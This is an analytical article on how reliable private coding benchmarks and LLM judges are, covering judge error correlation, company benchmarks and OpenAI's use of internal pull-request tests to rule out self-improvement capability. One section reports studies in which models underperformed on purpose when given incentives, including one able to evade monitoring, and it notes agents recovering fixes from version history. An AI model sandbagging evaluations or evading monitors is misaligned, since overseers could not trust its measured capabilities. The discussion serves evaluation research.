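Faros then tried to find out what affected the judge's scores. Adding comments to failed changes had almost no effect, even when the comments claimed that the code was correct. Adding logging, error handling and comments together to 149 failed Python changes lowered their scores by 0.05 on average. So an agent can't easily raise its score by padding its code. Faros suspects that the judge responds to how a model organizes its code overall, but it reached this explanation by ruling out others and hasn't tested it directly.

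The harness seems to affect the scores too. Failed changes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 in one harness and 0.47 in another. Faros attributes the difference to style, since the model was the same. But a better harness can also help a model get closer to a correct solution, so some of the difference may reflect the quality of the changes.

From these results, Faros estimates that its judge can reliably detect score differences of about 0.07 between systems, which corresponds to roughly ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. It now treats smaller differences as ties unless it can calibrate the scores using tasks with working tests.

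That matters for private code, where such tests may not exist. In *Which frontier AI models are actually worth paying for?* (2026), Faros graded three systems on 30 of its own merged pull requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.798, Claude Fable 5 0.752 and Kimi K3 0.705. The top two are 0.046 apart, so Faros calls them tied. The first and last are 0.093 apart, but Faros says that with one attempt at each of 30 tasks, it can't separate systems that differ by less than about 15 points (0.15).

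The three systems' median partial-credit scores were all between 90.6% and 93.3%, and Kimi K3's was the highest. Its average was lower mainly because it scored below 50% on nine tasks, compared with three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's typical work was as good as the others', but it seemed to go badly wrong more often.

### Three judges who each err 20% of the time

Adding judges can reduce errors a lot if the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three judges gives the wrong verdict on 20% of changes, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do:

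3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. But if they all err on the same code changes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many judges there are.

Real judges make some of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the judges err on exactly the same items. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

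A simple model shows the effect of correlated errors on three judges who each err 20% of the time. In the model, they all give the same verdict, right or wrong, on 56% of changes and judge independently on the rest, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.56.

| How the errors are related | Majority is wrong | Judges are unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
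| Independent | 10.4% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 15.8% | 79% | 14.6% |
| Identical | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The last column matters most to a benchmark's owner. If the judges were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 65 cases, and the owner could reasonably accept it without reading the code. But with a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong about once in seven.

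Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to solve this. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower (0.07). But adding five small open models to a panel of six leading models raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached on their own.

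Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models had to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.2. On one set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. On another set, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 9% of those.

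Neither study's main results are about code, so correlations on a company's code could be higher or lower. Kohli also deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

The closest evidence about coding work comes from *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues), a benchmark that includes questions about code, test writing and restructuring code. Three leading models judged the same work on 1,306 rubric items, and each pair agreed well, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.84. In a separate check of 200 items, three judges agreed with people about as well (0.78 to 0.88). These results are encouraging for narrow yes-or-no items that experts have written and checked, but agreement on the items doesn't show that the list is complete. If the invoice rubric left out the separator, the judges and human graders could all answer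 every item correctly and still approve the commas.

### Judges from the same company as the agent

A judge might also favour code from its own maker's models. Faros used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its comparison of three systems on private code, and one of the three was Claude Fable 5. The judge wasn't told which system had written each change, but a familiar style could still influence its verdict. Faros acknowledges this risk and plans to use judges from several companies.

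Claude Fable 5's second place doesn't rule out a bias, because an unbiased judge might have scored it lower. Hossain and colleagues' correlations don't show whether there is a bias either, because two judges can make the same mistakes without favouring anybody's models.

A company could look for this bias by having judges from both makers grade the same changes. Suppose a judge from company A gives A's agent an average of 0.80 and B's agent 0.74, while a judge from company B gives both agents 0.76. The two judges disagree by 0.06 about the gap between the agents, almost as much as the smallest difference that Faros trusts. At least one judge is probably biased, but you can't tell which from the scores. To find out, people have to grade a sample of the changes without knowing who wrote them. Averaging the two judges' scores would help only if their biases were about equal and opposite.

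### FrontierCode keeps the tests

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, combines tests with judges. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version. The grading is meant to assess whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, which is a higher standard than passing tests. In METR's March 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote FrontierCode's tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

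It largely keeps the grading methods of the first version, which Cognition released in June 2026. These include:

- **Hidden tests.** On complex tasks, a language model can first adapt the tests to harmless differences in the agent's code, such as function names.
- **A check of the agent's own tests.** The grader runs them on the base commit, where they should fail.
- **Limits on scope.** The grader checks which files the change touches and how many lines it alters.
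- **LLM review.** A judge compares the change with the maintainer's written criteria for matters such as readability and conventions.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning she wouldn't merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, so one with a broken import would get nothing if a hidden test caught it, however good the rest looked to a judge. Any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets, which means partial credit only separates changes that are already good enough to merge.

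Adapting the tests would work well for the invoice task. A model could replace `export_invoices_csv` with the agent's function name, and the test would then run and check for semicolons. This requires much less judgement from the model than deciding whether the whole change is correct. But the model could loosen the test too far, for example by treating the separator, like the function name, as a harmless difference, so someone still needs to check its edits.

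Blockers can be strict. One task in the first version asked agents to send every warning through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero. A careful reviewer could well object to that code, though another might merge it and ask for a tidier version later.

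Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to get a good score with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to check that the grader accepts it. This is a better check than scoring only the reference fix because it tests for both false acceptances and false rejections.

Cognition also found problems with relying on merged code. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from what the project originally merged. Some of these differences may reflect how the maintainers designed the tasks, but reviews also frequently found subtle edge cases in the original code, and one automated audit found a security hole. A company that writes its rubrics from merged code, as Faros did, could reward agents for repeating such mistakes.

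When FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's results, at 45.5%. By the benchmark's own standard, the share of its changes that are mergeable must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher, because changes that clear every blocker can still lose points on other criteria.

GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%. On the previous version, those three models were within seven points of each other. Cognition considers the wider spread an improvement. It may be, but a judge strongly biased toward one coding style could also spread the scores out.

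Cognition says the first version made 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it applies the 81% only to false acceptances and only in comparison with SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition said then that it didn't plan to release the tasks, so outsiders can't check either claim.

### Which verdicts people should read

Databricks avoided these problems by not using LLM judges. A company whose old code no longer runs may not have that option, and a company with working tests can still use a panel of judges to decide what its engineers should read.

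Suppose the invoicing company has three judges grade each of 200 attempts by agents, and the judges agree on 160 and split on 40. A split often means that the rubric is unclear or that the task allows more than one reasonable solution, so engineers have good reason to read those 40. But if they read only those, they will miss any mistake that all three judges share, and the measurements by Hossain and colleagues and by Kohli suggest that such mistakes are common.

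The engineers should therefore also read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, without seeing what the judges decided. If they read 30 and find three wrong, the error rate among the 160 is probably between 3% and 26%. That's a wide range, but the company couldn't treat unanimity as proof. Even if they find no errors in the 30, as many as 10% of the unanimous verdicts could be wrong.

Where the tests still run, the engineers should also review changes on which the tests and the panel disagree. If a change fails the tests but the panel approves it, a test may be unfair or a judge may have missed a bug. If a change passes the tests but the panel rejects it, the tests may be too weak or the rubric too strict.

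OpenAI had five people review each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro because one engineer's opinion isn't enough to settle the difficult cases. The company would also have to repeat the check when it changes the judges. Faros reruns its style audit whenever it changes the judge, the prompt, the scoring method or the model that writes the rubrics.

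## How have companies checked benchmarks built from their own code?

Databricks, Fullscript and Cursor have each published scores from a benchmark built on their own code, with some account of how they checked it. Meta has described two more benchmarks of this kind. The companies' checks range from reading every task by hand to testing whether stronger models score higher, but none of the companies has published how well people do on the same tasks. Without those results, the scores are much more useful for choosing between models than for working out how much of a company's work an agent can do.

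### Databricks read every task

Gaba and colleagues used scripts and AI to draft candidate tasks, then evaluated each one by hand. They improved poorly specified prompts and rewrote some tests to allow other solutions, which could reduce false rejections. They also made other tests more rigorous, which could reduce false acceptances. A reviewer who read the invoice prompt next to its five-line test would have had a good chance of noticing the function name and the semicolons.

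Besides the tests in the original pull request, the grader also runs every other test that Databricks' build system identifies as depending on the files the original developer changed. If an agent solves the task by editing other files, tests that depend only on those files won't run. Databricks doesn't use an LLM judge because it found that doing so rewards "sounding right over being right".

In the July 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 81%. Sonnet is cheaper per token but used 1.9 times as many tokens, so it cost $2.09 per task against $1.94 for Opus. GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was statistically tied with Opus and cost $1.28 per task. Databricks sorted the models into three tiers. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* gives the tiers' pass rates as 82–90%, 71–82%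 and 51–60%.

Gaba and colleagues don't say how many tasks the benchmark has, how many times each model attempted them or how large the margins of error are. This makes "statistically tied" hard to interpret, because two models are more likely to tie when there are fewer tasks. If each model passed about 87% of 50 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 13 points either way. With 500 tasks, it would be about four. Sonnet's six-point deficit would be larger than the margin of error with 500 tasks but not with 100. These figures treat the models' results as independent, and comparing them task by task would usually narrow the margins. Gaba and colleagues sensibly focus on the tiers and pay little attention to differences of a couple of points.

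They also don't say whether they ran the reference fixes through the finished tests. This check matters more than usual here because a rewritten test could reject the solution the company merged.

### Fullscript ran each task once

Fullscript classified six months of merged changes to see what its developers work on, and used the result to choose 36 tasks in eight families. The agent writes code in 23 of them, and the other 13 cover code review, questions about the repository and design planning. Most tasks are routine, but some contain a trap, such as a data format that another system relies on and that ordinary tests don't check. Most of the differences between models came from a few hard tasks.

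Every code task has to pass the before-and-after check. Each attempt gets a pass or fail verdict and a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the work it would save a developer. A change that edits the right file and passes half the hidden tests earns partial credit, but one that breaks a clinical-safety rule gets zero, even if all the tests pass.

The models' value scores are much closer together than their solve rates. Opus 4.8 solved 58% of the tasks in the first comparison and averaged 88.6 points. A solved task can earn at most 100, so Opus's failures must have averaged at least about 73. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 44%, and the same calculation gives about 73 for its failures too. Fullscript doesn't report timing engineers as they finished the failed attempts, so we don't know whether an attempt that scores 73 saves nearly three-quarters of the work.

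Fullscript compared models twice. The second time, it turned off the Claude models' skills, which are add-on packs of instructions and tools, because other companies' models couldn't load them.

| Model | Solved in first comparison | Solved in second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
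| GLM-5 | Not tested | 20 of 36 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | Not tested | 15 of 36 |

Opus gained five tasks, possibly because it worked better without the skills. But in a separate test on the 23 code tasks, adding skill packs never lowered its total and raised it by up to two. The gain could also be luck. If Opus had an even chance of passing each of 12 of the 36 tasks and always got the same result on the rest, its total would differ by five or more between two runs about 6% of the time. One run per task isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

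Small gaps in these tables are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Sonnet led Opus by one task in the first comparison and trailed by two in the second. Opus's lead over Haiku in the first comparison was five tasks, no larger than the change in Opus's own total. Its six-task lead over GLM-5 isn't much more reliable. The 12-task gap between Opus and Haiku in the second comparison is probably real. Fullscript acknowledges that the noise exceeds the gaps between models, and recommends Sonnet as the default partly because it cost less than half as much as Opus. That's a reasonable choice if Fullscript can accept the risk that Sonnet is several tasks worse.

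Fullscript also ran a Sonnet model in two harnesses, Claude Code and the much simpler Pi. The model solved 18 tasks in Claude Code and 22 in Pi. The result was the same on 30 of the 36 tasks, so the model must have solved five of the other six only in Pi. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that the model solves more tasks in Pi. Pi did use far fewer tokens.

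### The same wrong name in two harnesses

On one task, the agent made the same mistake about the name of an environment variable in both harnesses. An environment variable is a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. Fullscript gives this as an example of how little the harness changed the results. But it doesn't say where the agent could have found the right name, so either the agent or a missing requirement could have caused the failure.

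If the name first appears in the reference fix, the failure is a false rejection, as with `export_invoices_csv`. If the older code already uses the name, the agent should probably have checked.

The model made the same mistake in a second harness, but that doesn't help to decide between these explanations. A model could repeat a careless guess just as easily as a sensible guess at a name it hadn't been given. Fullscript's wording is ambiguous too. It calls the mistake a "guess", which suggests that the name was missing, but it also uses the word "misread", which suggests that the name was there.

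Fullscript could probably check this in a few minutes by searching the prompt and the base commit for the name. If the name is in neither, the prompt should state it. If it does appear, someone still has to judge whether a competent newcomer would have found it.

### CursorBench keeps its prompts vague

Cursor takes the tasks in CursorBench from its engineers' own sessions with coding agents. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median prompt is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public ones. Cursor thinks its tasks are closer to what developers ask for. It averages results over several runs to reduce noise, but doesn't say how many tasks there are or how it decides that a vague prompt is fair.

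One of its published examples shows why that matters. A user notices that some chat responses repeat a line, slightly longer each time. The user thinks this happens "mostly" in the model's reasoning before its answer, and wants to know how common it is in 954 files. To succeed, the agent must find the exact number of affected responses.

Cursor also published the core of the reference solution, which searches only the reasoning, requires at least three versions of the line, and ignores cases where the first version is longer than 50 characters. The prompt doesn't state any of these limits, and the word "mostly" suggests some cases are outside the reasoning. A careful engineer could choose different limits and get a different number, though every sensible method might give the same number on these files. Cursor could find out by asking several engineers to do the task, but it hasn't reported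 doing so.

Cursor describes a check that the other companies don't. It compares models with a "hybrid online-offline" process, which combines benchmark results with evidence from live use to keep its view of model quality in line with developers' experience. This could reveal that a model developers dislike scores well on the benchmark, though it wouldn't identify the faulty task.

Companies also read agents' transcripts when a score looks suspicious. Databricks did this and discovered that agents could recover fixes from its version history. When Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench, the Cursor team wondered whether it was cheating. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the team found it was solving problems that earlier models hadn't. Outsiders can't read the transcripts to check.

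CursorBench changes often, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Cursor's own model Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3, while its successor, Composer 2.5, scored 27.7% on version 4.0, which introduced new, longer tasks.

Even a small revision can change which model is ahead. For version 4.1, Cursor modified some tasks and gave agents more time. Gemini 4 Argon's score at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 56.0% to 54.5%. Some of the change may be random, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful.

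### Checking whether the better model wins

In Meta's Benchmark Factory, Shahidi and colleagues have an AI agent build a candidate benchmark and test it on models whose relative strength is already known. The agent accepts the benchmark only if stronger models pass clearly more tasks and no model's pass rate is extremely high or low. Otherwise, it revises the benchmark, usually by choosing different tasks, and tries again. A person reviews every benchmark the agent accepts.

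An agent that keeps revising a benchmark until it ranks models in the expected order might produce that order by chance. The researchers therefore tested the five finished benchmarks on models and settings that were not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks, and the older GPT-5.4 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high effort and 54.4% at low effort. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

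But the check can't detect an unfair task that every model fails, because removing it doesn't change the models' ranking. Engineers rated a sample of 30 tasks from the accepted benchmarks and judged six poor, four of them because they were unclear or underspecified.

The check can also go wrong in simpler ways. While the researchers were developing the check, Claude Opus 4.5 once scored 0% because its model identifier was invalid. The agent attributed the score to a lack of ability and lowered the pass mark. The team later withdrew its approval of the resulting benchmark.

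The researchers also tried deliberately bad graders. One read only the agent's description of its work, not the code. Its average scores still put all five pairs of models in the expected order, but it passed 90% to 96% of their attempts, while the real grader passed 64% to 73%. A grader can therefore rank models correctly while giving a very misleading idea of how often their code works.

### What each company checked

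Meta's other benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks. Because it keeps developers' requests verbatim, Jha and colleagues concentrated on finding suitable requests and relevant tests. An AI agent decides whether each test is related to the original change. On 50 examples, it agreed with two engineers' joint verdict 43 times. The engineers had initially agreed with each other on only 35, so this judgement isn't easy for people either.

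The table compares how the four companies checked their benchmarks, with a separate column for each of Meta's two. "Not stated" means that the company did not describe the check, though it may have done it.

| Check | Databricks | Fullscript | CursorBench | Harvest | Benchmark Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reviewed the prompts | Every task | Not stated | Not stated | Sample of an AI filter's decisions | 30 of about 600 tasks |
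| Makers loosened strict tests | Yes, by hand | Not stated | Improved grading on some tasks | Not stated | Uses an LLM judge |
| Makers ran the reference fix | Not stated | Every code task | Not stated | No, assumed it passes | 142 tasks |
| Models had repeated runs | Not stated | No | Yes | Three runs | No |
| People attempted the tasks | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |
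| Outsiders audited the tasks | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |

Databricks did the most to make individual tasks fair, while Fullscript has the clearest evidence that its reference fixes pass. Cursor and the Harvest team report repeated runs, but Databricks and Fullscript don't. A company could combine all these checks without showing its code to outsiders, but an outside audit would require access to the code. Epoch AI republishes CursorBench results from Cursor's leaderboard without running the tasks itself.

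### Choosing a model and measuring how much it can do

A benchmark can support a relative claim, such as that agent A does better than agent B on the same tasks, or an absolute claim, such as that A can complete 52% of a company's tasks. Relative claims can still be true when flaws in the benchmark make absolute claims badly wrong.

Suppose agent A passes 52% of the tasks and agent B passes 45%, and the company doesn't know how accurate its tests are. The table uses the correction formula to calculate the agents' true success rates under four assumptions about the tests' error rates. Each assumption uses the same error rates for both agents.

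| Correct changes that the tests fail | Wrong changes that the tests pass | A's true success rate | B's true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 52% | 45% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 87% | 75% |
| 0% | 30% | 31% | 21% |

A is better in every row, so the company can choose A without knowing which row is right, provided the seven-point gap isn't noise. But A's true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 87%. Engineers could help narrow that range by attempting the tasks to show which ones a person can pass from the prompt.

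The comparison works only if the flaws affect both agents about equally, since unequal error rates can reverse a ranking. CursorBench may have this problem when Cursor uses it to compare its own models with others. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness, on tasks designed to resemble real Cursor sessions, so the model may be better at guessing what Cursor's engineers leave unsaid. Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 61.3% to 58.2% on CursorBench, but lost by 73.7% to 75.8% when Cursor ran both on SWE-bench Multilingual. Being better at guessing what Cursor's engineers mean is useful at Cursor but may not help at other companies.

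Fullscript's comparison has a similar weakness. The company tuned its harness for Claude and used an Anthropic model to judge free-text answers. Sonnet passed all five code-review tasks and Qwen3 Coder Next passed none, but some of that gap could come from the harness or the judge. Fullscript acknowledges both problems but hasn't corrected for either.

With those cautions, a private benchmark can support several decisions without a human baseline. Databricks can reasonably use its results to choose GLM 5.2 over Opus for everyday work, because both attempted the same tasks and GLM cost about a third less. The number of tasks is unpublished, though, and may be too small to reveal a difference in quality. A benchmark can also show that models' scores are too close to decide the choice. The top three models on Harvest were within about a point of each other, and Jha and colleagues say such differences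 shouldn't decide which one to use. Faros was similarly cautious about close scores when it replayed its own merged work.

Databricks chose only self-contained, well-tested changes written by people, so the same results can't show that agents can do 87% of its engineering work. Harvest has a similar limit, since its filters favour clear, testable requests. *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, a later post by Mathur, Zhou and colleagues about automatically choosing models for tasks, calls benchmark tasks "unusually well-behaved". Databricks' developers often begin a real session with a symptom or a rough idea, and may then use the same session for something else.

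The 87% pass rate also doesn't show how Opus compares with Databricks' engineers. If the engineers would pass 88% of the tasks under the same conditions, most of Opus's failures might be on tasks with bad tests or missing information, but if they would pass 99%, most would probably be the model's own mistakes.

Choosing between models can also depend on how well one of them performs on its own. Databricks decided to send more work to cheaper models in its lowest tier, such as Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini, because it considers them highly effective at common tasks. To decide whether Haiku is good enough to change a setting or make a small edit, the company needs to know how often Haiku's changes on simple tasks work, not just that Opus is better. Weak tests would make that rate look higher than it is. Engineers could check by reading a random sample of Haiku's simple changes that passed the tests,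 which would take much less time than attempting the tasks themselves.

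## Can a low score on an internal benchmark rule out a capability?

If Databricks overestimates Haiku, some small changes will go wrong and somebody will have to redo them. A mistake could matter much more when OpenAI uses scores on its own private code as evidence that a new model lacks a potentially dangerous capability, as it has done.

OpenAI tests its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is roughly the ability to build better AI. Each area has a High level and a Critical level above it, and OpenAI applies safeguards to highly capable models. For self-improvement, the High threshold is "a performant mid-career research engineer". If a model were that good and the tests failed to show it, OpenAI could release it without safeguards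 it would otherwise have required.

### Tasks from OpenAI's own pull requests

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the testing and safety measures for a coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. One of the evaluations, OpenAI PRs, measures whether a model can reproduce pull requests by OpenAI's employees. The agent starts from the base commit, and its work must pass all the task's hidden tests. People wrote the prompts, the tests and some hints, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the hints are used.

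GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking. From this result and three other evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could rule out the High level.

By March 2026, a benchmark called Monorepo-Bench had replaced OpenAI PRs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its tasks come from a large internal repository, and the procedure is nearly the same. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly higher than earlier models, and OpenAI again ruled out the High level.

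OpenAI reports no engineer's score for either benchmark, although the threshold compares the model with an engineer. It does report experts' scores for some of its biology tests. In one, 19 scientists with PhDs looked for errors in published lab procedures, and in another, 12 did the same for unpublished ones. On the second test, a score of 36.4% matched the 80th percentile of the experts, so a model that scored 40% would have done better than most of them, though its score might seem low without that comparison.

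### From a low score to a missing capability

OpenAI doesn't set out its reasoning in full, but its argument seems to be this. A model as good as a mid-career research engineer would do about as well as the engineer on real pull requests. The engineer would get at least a certain score. The model scored clearly below that, so it isn't as good as the engineer.

If all of that is true, the conclusion follows. But without an engineer's score, outsiders can't check how far the model falls below an engineer. They also can't tell how many of its failures came from bad prompts or tests.

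OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. A lower bound can show that a model has a capability, since an agent that writes a correct change without help can evidently write that change. But a company needs an upper bound to rule out a capability, and a plain benchmark score doesn't provide one.

So the direction of an error matters as well as its size:

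| Problem | Effect on the score | Effect on a claim that the model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct changes | Too low | Weakens it |
| Prompts leave out requirements | Too low | Weakens it |
| The harness or time limit holds the model back | Too low | Weakens it |
| The model does badly on purpose | Too low | Weakens it |
| The model has seen the answers | Too high | Strengthens it |
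| Tests check too little | Too high | Strengthens it |
| Hints give away part of the solution | Too high | Strengthens it |

The last column is reversed for a claim that the model has the capability. If a model scores low even though its training data included some of the answers, the evidence that it lacks the capability is stronger than it looks. That could apply here, because OpenAI owns the code and trains the models. The pull requests are private, but that alone doesn't show that the code was left out of the training data.

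Sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, is a problem mainly for claims that a model lacks a capability. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.4 an incentive to underperform on a set of questions, and its accuracy dropped by six percentage points. It underperformed only when it had an explicit goal that gave it a reason to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model could underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Neither result suggests that a model held back on the coding tasks. But if one did, comparing its score with an engineer's wouldn't reveal it, because the gap would look like a real difference in ability.

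### A score of 60% with a ceiling of 70%

Suppose a company's internal benchmark has 100 tasks, and 30 of them have tests that any newcomer's correct change would fail. The highest realistic score is therefore 70%, but nobody has noticed. A new model scores 60%. The company assumes that a good engineer would score about 95%, so it sees a gap of 35 points and concludes that the model is far below the threshold.

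Engineers hired to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions score 63%. On the 70 fair tasks, the model succeeds 86% of the time and the engineers 90%. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their overall scores is about 13 points, so the model could be as good as the engineers or better.

The same 60% would mean something else if the engineers had done well:

| Engineers' score | What the model's 60% suggests |
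|---|---|
| Not measured | The model could be close to the engineers or far behind them |
| 63% | The model may be as good as the engineers |
| 92% | The model is well behind the engineers |

If engineers scored 92%, that would show that most of the tasks are possible, at least for them. If they were insiders, some might have passed unfair tests because they knew the team's habits. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify whether the mid-career engineer already knows the code. That could change whether a model meets the threshold, since METR found that newcomers to its own repository took many times as long as its maintainers.

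One of OpenAI's newer tests has a real ceiling below 100%. In NanoGPT, which OpenAI introduced with its GPT-5.6 models, an agent tries to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is the share of the time it saves:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

A score of 100% would require training a model in no time. OpenAI gives the best human result as 72.38%, so an agent that scored 65% would be fairly close to the best anyone has done. Without the human score, 65% would look mediocre. But the human score doesn't show where the High threshold should be, because the best human solution is probably a lot better than a typical mid-career engineer's.

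### Evidence beyond the pull requests

In addition to pull requests, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. A model succeeds if its work would earn at least a bronze medal, so the test includes a human baseline, though it comes from competitors rather than research engineers. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2-Codex on PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published AI research from scratch.

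If a model does badly on several different evaluations, faulty tasks are less likely to explain all the results. This is the best argument for OpenAI's approach, and it is stronger when the evaluations have different weaknesses. An unfair hidden test in Monorepo-Bench, for example, has no effect on a Kaggle score. But a poor harness or a model that deliberately underperforms could lower every score at once.

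The other test in both evaluations was OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It has 20 problems, such as unexplained drops in performance, that delayed major projects at OpenAI and each took a team more than a day to solve. The model gets the code and the records of the original runs, and has to explain what went wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score in the March 2026 results, at 8.33%, which is fewer than two problems.

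OpenAI later reviewed this test and found that some problems "were not solvable under test conditions", but did not say how many. Employees had solved all of these problems, but they may have been able to run new experiments or ask whoever wrote the code.

The model's score was so low that the faulty problems probably made little difference to the overall conclusion. If half the problems were impossible, a score of 8.33% would mean that the model solved about 17% of the rest. It could have solved half of the possible problems only if no more than three of the 20 were possible. A benchmark with many faulty problems can still show that a model does badly on the sound ones if the model's score is close enough to zero.

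But a very low score on these problems doesn't show that the model is worse than a mid-career engineer. OpenAI chose problems that had held up whole teams. An engineer working alone, with only the files the model had, might also solve very few.

OpenAI may well have better evidence than it publishes. Its employees use the models every day and would probably notice if one could take over an engineer's job. They may also have attempted the Monorepo-Bench tasks or removed the unfair ones. OpenAI looks for faults in its evaluations and discloses some of them. When it tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, it found that the grader of a public security benchmark couldn't reliably trace bugs to their source, which limited how high a model could score. It then improved the grader. In a biology test, it found that the name of a setting revealed that only one answer was correct.

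OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 were probably right, given the range of tests and its experience with its own models. The pull-request scores add little support for those verdicts without an engineer's score for comparison or an audit of the tasks.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI kept Monorepo-Bench for GPT-5.5, which again scored slightly higher than the models before it. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on a new test made from 41 real bugs in its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In the verdict of the self-improvement section, OpenAI still names GPT-5.4 Thinking as the model that didn't reach High, presumably because someone copied the paragraph from the earlier card.

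With GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench because scores on it were becoming saturated, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A because of the impossible problems. Saturation usually means that scores are approaching the maximum and no longer separate good models from better ones. That would suggest that few of the tasks were impossible. (Scores also stop rising if most of the remaining tasks are broken, so it would help to know why the last few failed.)

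According to OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 models were still below High. So in its view, a model can do very well on pull requests without being as good as a mid-career research engineer. That's reasonable, since an engineer also has to decide which experiments are worth running and works without a prompt for each change. But it means that Monorepo-Bench could only help to rule the capability out, and only until models did well on it.

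A benchmark used to rule out a capability is most prone to error when a model scores close to what an engineer would get, shortly before the benchmark stops being useful. At that point, a few bad tasks can determine the conclusion. If a model scores only 10%, a huge number of tasks would have to be bad to hide ability equal to an engineer's.

The debugging test may have reached that stage with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but the card's text doesn't give the threshold or explain how OpenAI chose it. If the threshold were 85%, a model would need to solve 35 bugs, and three unfair failures would be enough to wrongly place Astra below it.

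Although researchers had fixed all 41 bugs, 100% isn't a fair human score, because the set contains only bugs that somebody managed to fix, and the people who fixed them knew the experiments. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, but called the estimates very rough. They help show that the model did worse on longer problems, but they don't show how many of the 41 bugs another engineer would solve.

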